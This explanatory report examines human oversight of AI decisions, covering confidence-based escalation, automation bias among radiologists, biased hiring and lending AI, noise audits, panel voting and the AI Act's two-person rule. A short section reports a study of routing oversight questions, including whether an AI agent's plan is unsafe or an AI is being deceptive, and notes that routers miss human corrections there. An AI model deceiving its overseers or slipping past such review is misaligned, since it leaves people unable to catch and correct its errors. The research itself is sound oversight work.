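The higher sensitivity is encouraging, but finding more cancers isn't always good for patients, because some cancers would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the early growths that cause the most concern about overtreatment. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive.

The trial can't show what routing did by itself. The lower workload came from dropping second readings, but the marks on the images may better explain the extra cancers detected. The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the scores, hoping they would look harder at high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms about low-risk ones. A scan with a low score had only one reader, who knew that the program had rated it low-risk. The overall results don't suggest that this caused harm, but the human check wasn't independent of the AI. The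 study also used only one AI product and one make of scanner, and most of its 16 radiologists were experienced.

MASAI is also a much less extreme form of escalation than the example of 100,000 decisions, because a radiologist still read every scan and the work still grew with the number of women screened. *ScreenTrustCAD*, another trial, comes closer to testing AI without a human reader. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.04. That's promising for mammograms, where programmes can follow patients for years and count the cancers they missed, but many organisations that use AI never learn which of its decisions were wrong.

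### Confident errors

Routing by confidence or risk score fails when the AI gives a wrong answer with high confidence. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined which cancers two versions of a mammogram-reading program put in the highest risk group, a score of 10. The older version, apparently the one used in MASAI, gave that score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. The newer version gave it to 93.5% and 44.5%, respectively.

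Under MASAI's rules, more than half of the interval cancers would therefore have had only one reader. Some may have been invisible on the scan, so a second reader might not have helped. But the upgrade improved scores only for cancers that screening already found.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested routing on a much wider range of tasks. They collected answers from people and AI models to 3,957 questions, many of them close to real oversight work, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The majority vote of three paid raters was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. The raters and Sonnet often made different mistakes, so a perfect router, which always picked the right answer if either had it, would have reached 78.0%.

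The actual routers fell far short of that. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, with several routing methods for each. Even when they picked the method that did best on the test questions, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Routing improved accuracy in some combinations but reduced it in others.

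Rishub Jain led both this study and the earlier one in which a threshold raised accuracy, so a difference in outlook is unlikely to explain why the results differ. A more likely reason is that the fact-checker did one familiar task and its confidence matched its accuracy fairly well. Shi and colleagues set their thresholds on a mixture of tasks, then applied them to all the datasets, including two kept out of training. A threshold will probably work better on one stable task than on everything an organisation's AI does.

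To choose which cases to escalate, an AI's wrong answers need lower confidence scores than its right ones, and making the scores better calibrated doesn't necessarily achieve this. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. An AI that was right 65% of the time and reported 65% confidence in every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be useless for choosing what to escalate. With Sonnet's stated confidence, a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Rescaling the scores improved their calibration but didn't necessarily make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

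Two kinds of router also missed many of the same useful human corrections on questions about whether an AI was being deceptive. One used the consistency of the AI's answers, and the other used a second AI to choose who should answer based on the question's content. Adding a second automated router may therefore give little protection where the first one fails.

Reviewers can still miss an AI's error after a case is escalated if they see the AI's answer. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, raters were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time when they saw a list of answers suggested by the AI. The researchers caution that this comparison doesn't prove the suggestions caused the drop. If they did, an organisation could send cases to the right experts and still lose much of the benefit by showing them the AI's answer too early.

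### Full queues and drifting thresholds

The example needs 500 hours of expert time a day. If the experts have only 400 hours, they finish 1,600 of the 2,000 escalated cases and leave 400 for the next day. After five days, the backlog equals a full day's escalated cases. The organisation can hire more experts, let cases wait, shorten the reviews or escalate fewer cases.

A late loan decision is usually a nuisance, but a late reading of a head scan could kill someone, so whether cases can wait depends on the work. Shortening each review from 15 to 12 minutes would clear the queue. If it also cut the share of errors that experts recognised from 70% to 55%, they would catch 330 errors a day instead of 420. The records would still show that an expert had reviewed every escalated case. The drop to 55% is invented, but Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands after many requests, which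 makes some loss of quality plausible.

Managers could instead change the threshold so that only 1.6% of cases reach the experts. If volume then doubles and the number of staff doesn't, they have to cut the share again, to 0.8%. After a few rounds, the threshold reflects the staffing budget rather than a level of risk that someone decided to accept. Each cut may still look harmless, because it drops the least suspicious cases in the queue.

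MASAI's threshold also began as a share of the workload. The program's maker had calibrated the scores so that each would cover about a tenth of examinations, which makes staffing easier to plan but doesn't establish how many missed cancers are acceptable. The trial then measured interval cancers to check whether the threshold was safe. An organisation that moves its threshold whenever the queue grows skips this safety check.

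As the threshold drifts, the backlog shrinks and experts make fewer corrections, which can look like an improvement. The organisation could set a maximum error rate for unescalated cases and give control of the threshold to someone who isn't responsible for clearing the queue. Random audits of unescalated cases would show whether the routing still works. In the example, 0.41% of unescalated cases are wrong, compared with 1% of all decisions. If the rate among unescalated cases rose to 1%, escalation would be no better than picking cases at random, and a sample of 730 would contain about seven errors instead of three.

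## What domain experts add when they review AI outputs

Sending a difficult case to an expert helps only if she can tell when the AI is wrong. The example of 100,000 daily decisions was based on experts recognising 70% of the errors they receive. In experiments with working professionals, that share has varied widely, and in some it fell below 40% when the professionals could see the AI's wrong output. Experts know things the AI doesn't, but whether they can use that knowledge depends largely on how their employer sets up the job.

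### What expertise supplies and what it doesn't

An experienced radiologist has seen many scans in which an old scar or a blurred image looked like disease, so she has a good idea of which errors are plausible. She may also know information the AI was never given, such as why a doctor ordered the scan. She signs the report, and patients and licensing bodies can hold her responsible for it, so she also has her own reasons to check the AI's work.

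Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what else an overseer needs. They come from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, and they take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. In their view an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

| Condition | What the overseer needs | What expertise adds | What depends on the employer |
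|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An available action that would really change the outcome | Sometimes a little, such as knowing how to do the task without the AI | Authority to override, and tools that let her do it |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to see the risk and know how to reduce it | A lot, since she can recognise a wrong output | Time, access to the case file, training on the system's faults |
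| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, including staying attentive | Nothing directly | Workload, breaks, a job that isn't mind-numbing |
| Fitting intentions | Wanting to reduce the risk | Nothing directly | Pay, targets, freedom from conflicting duties |

Sterz and colleagues link domain expertise only to causal power and epistemic access, and they are tentative about causal power. Expertise therefore doesn't prevent exhaustion or guarantee good intentions. A knowledgeable admissions officer may be a racist who overrides the AI whenever it ranks Black applicants highly. Professional duties might fill part of this gap, but Sterz and colleagues think accountability can either help or harm oversight. Someone who has to justify her decisions may pay closer attention, but if she has to file a report only when she overrides the AI, she may let a doubtful output stand.

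They also define moral responsibility as meeting all of the first three conditions. By that definition, an expert who had no time to open the case file isn't morally responsible for missing the error in it, even if she signed the decision. They warn that legal responsibility may differ. The scheme is a set of definitions and arguments, and they say that some of the links between working conditions and effectiveness still need empirical research.

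The AI Act makes employers responsible for choosing and supporting overseers, but it requires providers to enable those overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this bias arises in the employer's workplace, and that psychologists trace it to motivation and organisation as well as software design. A provider can add an on-screen warning but can't reduce the number of cases waiting for review. Laux and Ruschemeier want future technical standards to draw on current research and hold both providers and employers accountable.

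### Radiologists with a more accurate AI

If experts know things that the AI doesn't, an expert who sees the AI's prediction should do better than either the expert or the AI alone. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* with 227 professional radiologists. Most worked for teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely for hospitals, and 33 were staff radiologists in Vietnam. The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford, estimated how likely each abnormality was, and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

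The researchers showed radiologists X-rays alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI was trained only on images. To judge accuracy, the researchers compared each answer with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

On that measure the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but didn't make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their distance from the panel's verdict by 4%. This modest gain is good evidence that experts can use context that the AI lacks. However, the panel had also seen the clinical history, which may have helped the radiologists who saw it to agree with the panel.

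Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, or when the radiologist was unsure. They did harm when the AI was uncertain, or when the radiologist had been confident without it.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, which the researchers call *automation neglect*, and treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based largely on the same image.

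Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of having a condition, which is odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a faint shadow that is four times as likely in patients with the condition as in those without it. Her odds should rise to 4 to 9, or about 31%. The AI then flags the scan, and its flag is also four times as likely when the condition is present. If the two pieces of evidence were independent, she could multiply again:

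1/9 × 4 × 4 = 16/9, or about 64%

But if the AI is responding to the same shadow, its flag adds no new information, and the right answer is still 31%. If she also underweights the AI, treating its factor of four as two, she arrives at odds of 8 to 9, or 47%, which is still too high. (The numbers are invented.) In the researchers' model, underweighting alone would still leave radiologists better off with the AI than without it, but double counting can make them worse off.

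The researchers calculate that for most patients it is best to let either the radiologist or the AI decide alone. This fits the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. It casts doubt on the way organisations usually design review, with an expert looking at the AI's answer and approving or changing it. The result may change, because the image-reading AI dates from 2019 and many more patients would benefit from a radiologist with AI assistance if radiologists learned to combine their own reading with the AI's properly.

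### Wrong suggestions and years of experience

The radiologists in Agarwal's study mostly gave the AI too little weight. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed the opposite failure, giving it too much weight, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by deliberately showing radiologists wrong suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

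| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones. An organisation that assessed its reviewers only on cases the AI got right would see no reason to pay for experience.

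Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those 12 mammograms wrong. It is less clear how many of these errors the AI caused because, as Diagnostic Imaging reported, the researchers didn't have the radiologists read without AI for comparison. The 12 mammograms may have been harder than the others. But inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than both other groups to follow suggestions that were too high, which is harder to explain by difficulty alone.

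In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) make the missing comparison, though with far fewer people. Ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong: 14 cancers it missed and 14 healthy women it flagged.

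On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the experienced specialists reading the images had a median sensitivity of 71% by themselves and 39% with the AI. That is a drop from about ten cancers to five or six. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often when they had the AI.

The AI's false alarms did much less damage. With the AI, the readers cleared 39% of the women it had wrongly flagged, compared with 21% without it. In one normal case described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when they read alone, but only two did with the AI, even though it had put three marks on the images.

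One explanation is that experts can examine and reject a mark, but nothing prompts them to look where a mark is missing. But everyone read without AI first and with it second, and the readers may have become less willing to recall women in the second round. That would also have made them miss more cancers and clear more healthy patients. The test set also contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see, so the fall to 39% is weak evidence of how many cancers readers would miss in ordinary screening.

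An AI that is usually right can raise experts' average accuracy even if they follow some of its errors. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes another eye-tracking study, in which AI support improved radiologists' accuracy and drew more of their attention to suspicious areas. In that study, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, and Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reported that sensitivity and reading time were comparable with and without the AI. In the much larger MASAI trial, radiologists with AI support found more cancers. None of this contradicts Taib and colleagues, because a screening programme may do better overall with AI while its radiologists get worse at their job as overseers, which is to catch the cancers that the AI misses.

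### Five years in a working hospital

Radiologists in an experiment know that researchers are watching and that no patient is waiting. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) instead covers routine care at a large American academic health system, with 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill. Between 2019 and 2022, the hospitals introduced an AI tool that moved a scan up the queue and showed an orange alert when it detected a clot.

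Radiologists reviewing an AI's results for suspected clots agreed with 97% of the negative ones and 84% of the positive ones. This resembles mammography, where experts questioned positive results more readily than negative ones. But most patients with a suspected clot don't have one, so a negative result is more likely to be right than a positive one.

In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the rate could have fallen because radiologists learned from later cases that the AI was usually right, or because they stopped checking so carefully. Patient deaths stayed roughly the same after the hospitals began using the AI, which is reassuring, but deaths are too coarse a measure to show whether radiologists were missing more of its errors.

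Individual radiologists also used the AI very differently, even after years of practice. Some rejected half of the clots it flagged, and others rejected almost none. Those who hovered over a moderate share of alerts to open them agreed with the AI most often (91%). Agreement was 81% both among those who opened few alerts and among those who opened many. The researchers suggest that some were bypassing the AI and others were examining it closely. If so, a manager who looked only at override rates would group the least careful reviewers with the most careful.

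Later scans help only a little in determining whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Of the 35,896 patients whose first scan went through the AI, 3.8% had another within 30 days. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot on the first scan and the AI had not, both found no clot on 54% of the repeat scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or the clot may have dissolved with treatment.

### Hiring and lending

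Experts in radiology agree that the aim is to find the disease. Oversight is harder when the AI's error is unfairness and the overseer may share the prejudice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) studied this problem for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany.

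The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. A third of the professionals decided alone, a third had recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

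The researchers told some participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but those participants followed it as often as others followed the fair AI, and their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, partly because participants overrode it to suit their own preferences. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

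Adding up sums is a poor stand-in for a job, and no real loans were at stake. But the experiment casts serious doubt on the hope that knowing about an AI's bias will protect people. These professionals knew how to choose applicants, knew that the AI was biased and had the power to overrule it. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, they had causal power and a good deal of epistemic access, but many of them may have lacked fitting intentions. The generic AI was also more accurate than the fair one on its training data, so participants who wanted to earn more had some reason to follow it.

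The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants and held workshops with them. These participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. Thirteen volunteers are too few to represent a profession, but their request is reasonable. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's group for testing policy ideas, concluded that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. Employers who want overseers to put fairness first probably have to tell them so and stop basing their pay only on performance.

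### Keeping experts expert

If experience helps radiologists resist wrong AI suggestions, an organisation has to keep producing experienced radiologists. The very experienced group in Dratsch's experiment had presumably learned to read mammograms mostly without AI. A trainee who sees the AI's marks on every image may work for as many years without as much practice reading them unaided, and could still respond to a wrong suggestion as a beginner does.

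The readers in Taib's study did worse with the AI than without it on cancers the AI missed, which is evidence that they relied on it. The mammography experiments don't measure whether doctors lose skill from using AI. To test that, a hospital would have to compare the same doctors' unaided work before and after a long period with AI, and check that they weren't also seeing more patients or different kinds of patient.

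Radiologists have begun to worry about how AI affects training. According to AuntMinnie, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna wrote in an editorial on the Taib study that hospitals should take particular care with residents and young radiologists, and should study how automation bias affects learning. A commentary on the same findings, AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, argues that telling trainees to embrace AI gives them no practical guidance.

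The danger for role-based oversight is that reviewers could lose skill while keeping the same role. A hospital would still have a qualified radiologist reviewing the AI's outputs, and on ordinary cases she would still agree with an AI that is usually right. Regular practice without AI, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend, would help preserve her skill, and testing her without AI on cases with known answers would show whether she still had it. Both take time that the hospital may have hoped the AI would save.

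### People trained to spot AI failures

An overseer doesn't have to be an expert in the task. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, distinguishes domain experts from people trained to detect AI failures. In a hospital, a technical overseer might monitor the whole system while doctors judge individual outputs.

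The radiologist is better able to spot an individual error, such as calcium flagged as a bleed or a result that doesn't fit the patient's symptoms. The technical overseer may be unable to read a head scan, but like the clinical safety officer in the hospital example, she can see patterns across many scans, such as a drop in the AI's confidence on images from one scanner.

Discrimination is also often easier for a technical overseer to spot, because a manager who looks at one pair of applicants can nearly always find a respectable reason for choosing the man. An overseer who looks at 5,000 choices can see how often the AI prefers men over women with the same qualifications. She may still need a recruitment expert to say which qualifications matter for the job.

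Ditz and colleagues draw the distinction but don't test which group catches more errors. The two kinds of knowledge can also overlap. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a system's errors during training became better at detecting them later. A radiologist could practise on the AI's known misses before she starts reviewing its work, although this won't necessarily prepare her for new failures.

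### What the reviewer's job needs

AI can slow experts down, though employers often expect it to save time and may shorten each review. In Agarwal's experiment, AI predictions made radiologists about 4% slower. In the NHS readers' study, according to AuntMinnie, the median reading time was 25 seconds for cases without prompts and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. It's safer for an employer to measure how long a careful review takes and set the workload from that, because an expert without time to look at the evidence loses the main advantage she was hired for.

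Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers could also record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who see an answer first tend to notice information that agrees with it. The record also shows what the expert would have done alone, so the organisation can check whether the AI is helping her. But an independent first reading doesn't ensure that she combines the two answers well. In one arm of Agarwal's experiment, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without AI and then again with it. When the researchers pooled this arm with another in which radiologists read the same cases under every condition, the AI still made them less accurate on cases where they had been confident alone. It may work better to send disagreements to a second expert who hasn't seen either answer. This requires another reading, so it suits decisions where a mistake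 would be serious.

Experts need to learn how their cases turned out to know whether to trust the AI more or less. The fall in rejected clots from 30% to 12% could be good or bad, depending on whether radiologists had followed up the disputed cases or merely grown used to the alerts. Ordinary follow-up gives biased feedback because doctors mostly order further tests when someone suspects a problem. A radiologist therefore rarely hears about a disease that she and the AI both missed, so feedback should include a random sample of the cases on which they agreed.

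Overriding the AI also has to be safe for the person who does it. Dratsch told RSNA that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. But if the employer demands an explanation only for overrides, agreeing with the AI becomes the easy choice. The employer could instead ask for reasons in randomly selected cases, whether or not the expert agreed with the AI, and judge whether her decision was sensible given what she knew. Someone other than the manager responsible for speed or sales should make that judgment. Sterz and colleagues describe a recruiter who has to prevent unfairness and also invite only the candidates who look best on paper. She can't fully do both when they conflict, however much she knows about recruitment.

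## Whether panels and procedures reduce noise

Even with enough time and sensible incentives, two qualified reviewers may judge the same AI output differently. Averaging several judgments reduces this noise by an easily calculated amount if the reviewers make different mistakes. If they share their mistakes, for instance because they all saw the same AI answer first, adding reviewers helps much less. Expert committees still disagree a good deal in practice, partly about values, and averaging can hide disagreements about values without resolving them.

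### Bias, noise and total error

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, brought the subject to a wide audience in the book *Noise* (2021). As Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, bias (the average error) and noise contribute to total error in the same way:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Mean squared error is the average of the squared errors. Noise here is the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how widely they spread around their average.

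Suppose loan officers review an AI's estimates of how likely applicants are to default. On average the officers put the risk 6 percentage points too high, and their errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, so their mean squared error is 36 + 100 = 136. Removing the bias completely would reduce the mean squared error to 100, while halving the standard deviation to 5 points would reduce it to 36 + 25 = 61. Yet the bank is more likely to notice the bias than the noise, because one unfair refusal can reveal prejudice, but detecting noise requires comparing many judgments.

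strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* summarises the book's three types of noise, which the loan officers might show as follows:

- *Level noise* is a difference between people's average judgments. One officer is stricter than her colleague with nearly everyone.
- *Pattern noise* is a difference in how people respond to particular cases. One officer worries about self-employed applicants and another about recent graduates, though both are equally strict overall.
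- *Occasion noise* is variation within one person. An officer might approve an application in the morning and refuse the same one late in the afternoon.

A bank can correct level noise fairly easily by adjusting the strict officer's scores. Pattern noise is harder to remove, because the officers really do see the cases differently.

### How a noise audit works

Organisations often don't know how much noise they have. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, in *Noise*, an article with the same title as the book, describe a financial firm that found out by accident. A longtime customer mistakenly sent the same application to two of its offices, received very different quotes and took the business to a competitor. A noise audit does this on purpose:

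1. The organisation picks people who do the same job and whom it treats as interchangeable.
2. It writes realistic cases and a precise question about each, preferably one with a number as the answer.
3. Everyone judges the same cases, without seeing anyone else's answers.
4. The organisation measures how far the answers to each case differ.

A noise audit doesn't require knowing the right answers, because differences between answers to the same case reveal noise. Executives at an insurance company expected variability of about 10% among their underwriters, but Kahneman and his colleagues found about 55% when they ran an audit.

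This procedure needs two additions when it is used on reviewers of AI outputs. Showing each reviewer some cases twice, several weeks apart, would separate occasion noise from the other types. Running the audit with and without the AI's answer would show how much seeing that answer makes reviewers agree. That agreement isn't necessarily good, since reviewers who all copied the AI would show no noise but would repeat all its mistakes.

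### What averaging removes

Suppose *n* reviewers each estimate the same quantity. Each reviewer's errors have a standard deviation of *s*, and the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of *r*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together exactly. The variance of the average is the sum of *n* individual variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

[*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] ÷ *n*² = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

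More reviewers shrink only the second term. The first, *rs*², is the error they have in common, and it stays the same however many of them there are. For *s* = 10, the standard deviation of the average is:

| Reviewers | Unrelated errors (*r* = 0) | Partly shared errors (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| No limit | 0 | 7.1 |

If reviewers' errors are partly shared, a bank that went from five reviewers to twenty would quadruple its reviewing costs with almost no further reduction in noise. Averaging also does not reduce bias. If five loan officers each overestimate risk by an average of 6 points, so will their panel.

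Showing reviewers the same AI output can raise *r*. Suppose the AI's errors also have a standard deviation of 10, and the reviewers' errors start out unrelated to the AI's and to each other. If each reviewer settles halfway between her own estimate and the AI's, the standard deviation of her errors falls from 10 to 7.1. But all five reviewers' estimates now contain half of the same AI error, which makes *r* = 0.5. The standard deviation of their average is 5.5, compared with 4.5 if none of them had seen the AI's estimate, so the panel is less accurate even though each reviewer is more accurate. The bank would do better to hide the AI's estimate from the reviewers and average it in as a sixth opinion, which would lower the standard deviation to 4.1.

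The damage depends on how much people rely on the AI. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists moved only about 18% of the way towards its predictions. If five reviewers did the same in this example, they would also reach about 4.1, so showing them the AI's answer would do no harm. In practice, reviewers and AI often work from the same image or file, so their errors are probably related even before they see each other's answers.

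### Majority votes and hard cases

Many oversight decisions are a choice between yes and no, which a panel settles by voting. If three reviewers are each right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three reviewers judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right about 78% of the time (0.343 for all three being right plus 0.441 for exactly two). For a panel of five, the figure is 84%. This result is known as Condorcet's jury theorem. The effect reverses when reviewers are wrong more often than right. If each is right only 40% of the time, a panel of three is right 35% of the time and a panel of five 32%.

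Even good reviewers can be right less than half the time on difficult cases. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, this happened to very experienced radiologists when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Suppose reviewers are right on 90% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones, and 60% of cases are easy. Their overall accuracy is again 70%. But a panel of three now reaches only 72%, and a panel of five does very slightly worse, because it loses a little more on hard cases than it gains on easy ones.

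This is a problem for organisations that escalate hard cases to a panel, because voting may make decisions on those cases worse. Before setting up a panel, an organisation could use cases with known answers to check whether individual reviewers are right more than half the time on the kind of case the panel will receive.

### The two-person rule in the AI Act

The AI Act has one explicit rule about the number of overseers, which covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera against a database. Under Article 14(5) in the European Commission's text, nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with suitable competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. There is a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the rule doesn't apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These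 are some of the areas where a false match could do the most harm.

Laux, commenting on the draft, argued that if the rule was meant to make oversight more competent, it should require a third person, because combining two people's judgments almost never improves accuracy. He is right about majority voting. Two people who judge independently and are each right 70% of the time agree on the right answer in 49% of cases and split in 42%. If a coin toss settles the splits, they are right 49% + 21% = 70% of the time, the same as one person alone.

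He is wrong about numerical estimates, where a second independent reviewer halves the variance. And Article 14(5) doesn't use a majority vote at all, because either person can block the match. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and correctly confirms 90% of true ones, and their errors are independent. (The numbers are invented.)

| Rule | False matches confirmed | True matches confirmed |
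|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 90% |
| Both of two reviewers must confirm | 9% | 81% |
| Two of three reviewers must confirm | 22% | 97% |
| All three reviewers must confirm | 3% | 73% |

Adding a third person and letting the majority decide would more than double the false matches that get through. The two-person rule makes sense if wrongly identifying someone is much worse than missing a match, which is a reasonable view when the result could be an arrest. Laux also suggested that the rule might be meant to guard against bad incentives. It would help with that too, since someone who wanted a false match confirmed would have to persuade two people.

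The drop from 30% to 9% depends on the two reviewers making unrelated mistakes. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, both will wrongly confirm about 20% of false matches (0.3² + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7). Some correlation is likely, because both reviewers look at the same two faces and know that the system reported a match. Requiring them to confirm the match "separately" helps only if the second reviewer doesn't know what the first decided. A deployer could measure the actual rate by adding known false matches and counting how many both reviewers confirm.

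### How often experts disagree about AI outputs

In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical AI, physicians read an AI's answer to a health question and judged whether it met a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 answer-criterion pairs. Nearly all the pairs had only two graders, and the graders disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs. The physicians said yes 77% of the time, and two physicians answering at random at that rate would have disagreed about 35% of the time. The physicians therefore did better than chance, but by less than their 77.5% agreement suggests.

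Very little of this was level noise, meaning differences in how strict the physicians were. Those differences accounted for 2.4% of the variance in their answers, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Retraining a hospital's harshest and most lenient reviewers would therefore do little to reduce disagreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute another 81.8% of the variance to pattern and occasion noise. That is probably too high, because their statistical model has no term for the AI's answer, so real differences between good and bad answers are counted as noise. A rough check puts noise of all kinds at around 60% of the variance, which is still the largest part. For yes-or-no judgments, the variance between people judging the same answer is half the rate at which pairs of them disagree, which gives about 0.11 out of a total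 of 0.18.

Nobody in HealthBench graded the same answer twice, so its data can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies suggesting that occasion noise could be large. When pathologists looked again at a slide showing atypia (abnormal cells that aren't cancer), they agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared how two independent groups of physicians graded the same AI answers to 250 cases and reported "substantial but non-uniform" agreement. The physicians often disagreed about answers that were broadly plausible but didn't spell out when to seek emergency care, which drugs to avoid or how to follow up. In HealthBench, physicians similarly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers but split over the ones in between. As obvious errors become rarer,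 reviewers of AI may see more of these middling answers.

### When two committees judge the same work

These physicians all worked alone, but two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested whole committees. The organisers secretly sent about a tenth of submitted papers to two independent committees, each with several reviewers and a more senior researcher in charge. Although the papers were about AI rather than produced by it, few studies come closer to testing whether a second panel of experts would reach the same verdict.

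| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees split | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Splits expected if committees accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About half | 50.6% |

The 2021 rates are very close to those for pairs of physicians in HealthBench. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that many of the disputed papers were borderline. If a split counts as agreement whenever one committee had marked its decision as one that could go either way, the 2021 disagreement rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. But the 23.0% counts 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews as agreements. Without them it would be about 27%. Some authors also replied only to the committee that had given them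 higher scores, which may have increased disagreement between the two committees.

On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions, so anyone who saw only one committee would have thought the case was clear.

Discussion did little to increase agreement between committees. In 2021 the reviewers scored papers, then read the authors' replies and debated. The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before the replies and debate, and 0.586 afterwards. If debate had helped each committee find a paper's true quality, their scores should have moved noticeably closer. Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews. Of those who answered, 48% said the paper could have been either accepted or rejected, 45% stood by their own decision and 7% thought the other committee was right.

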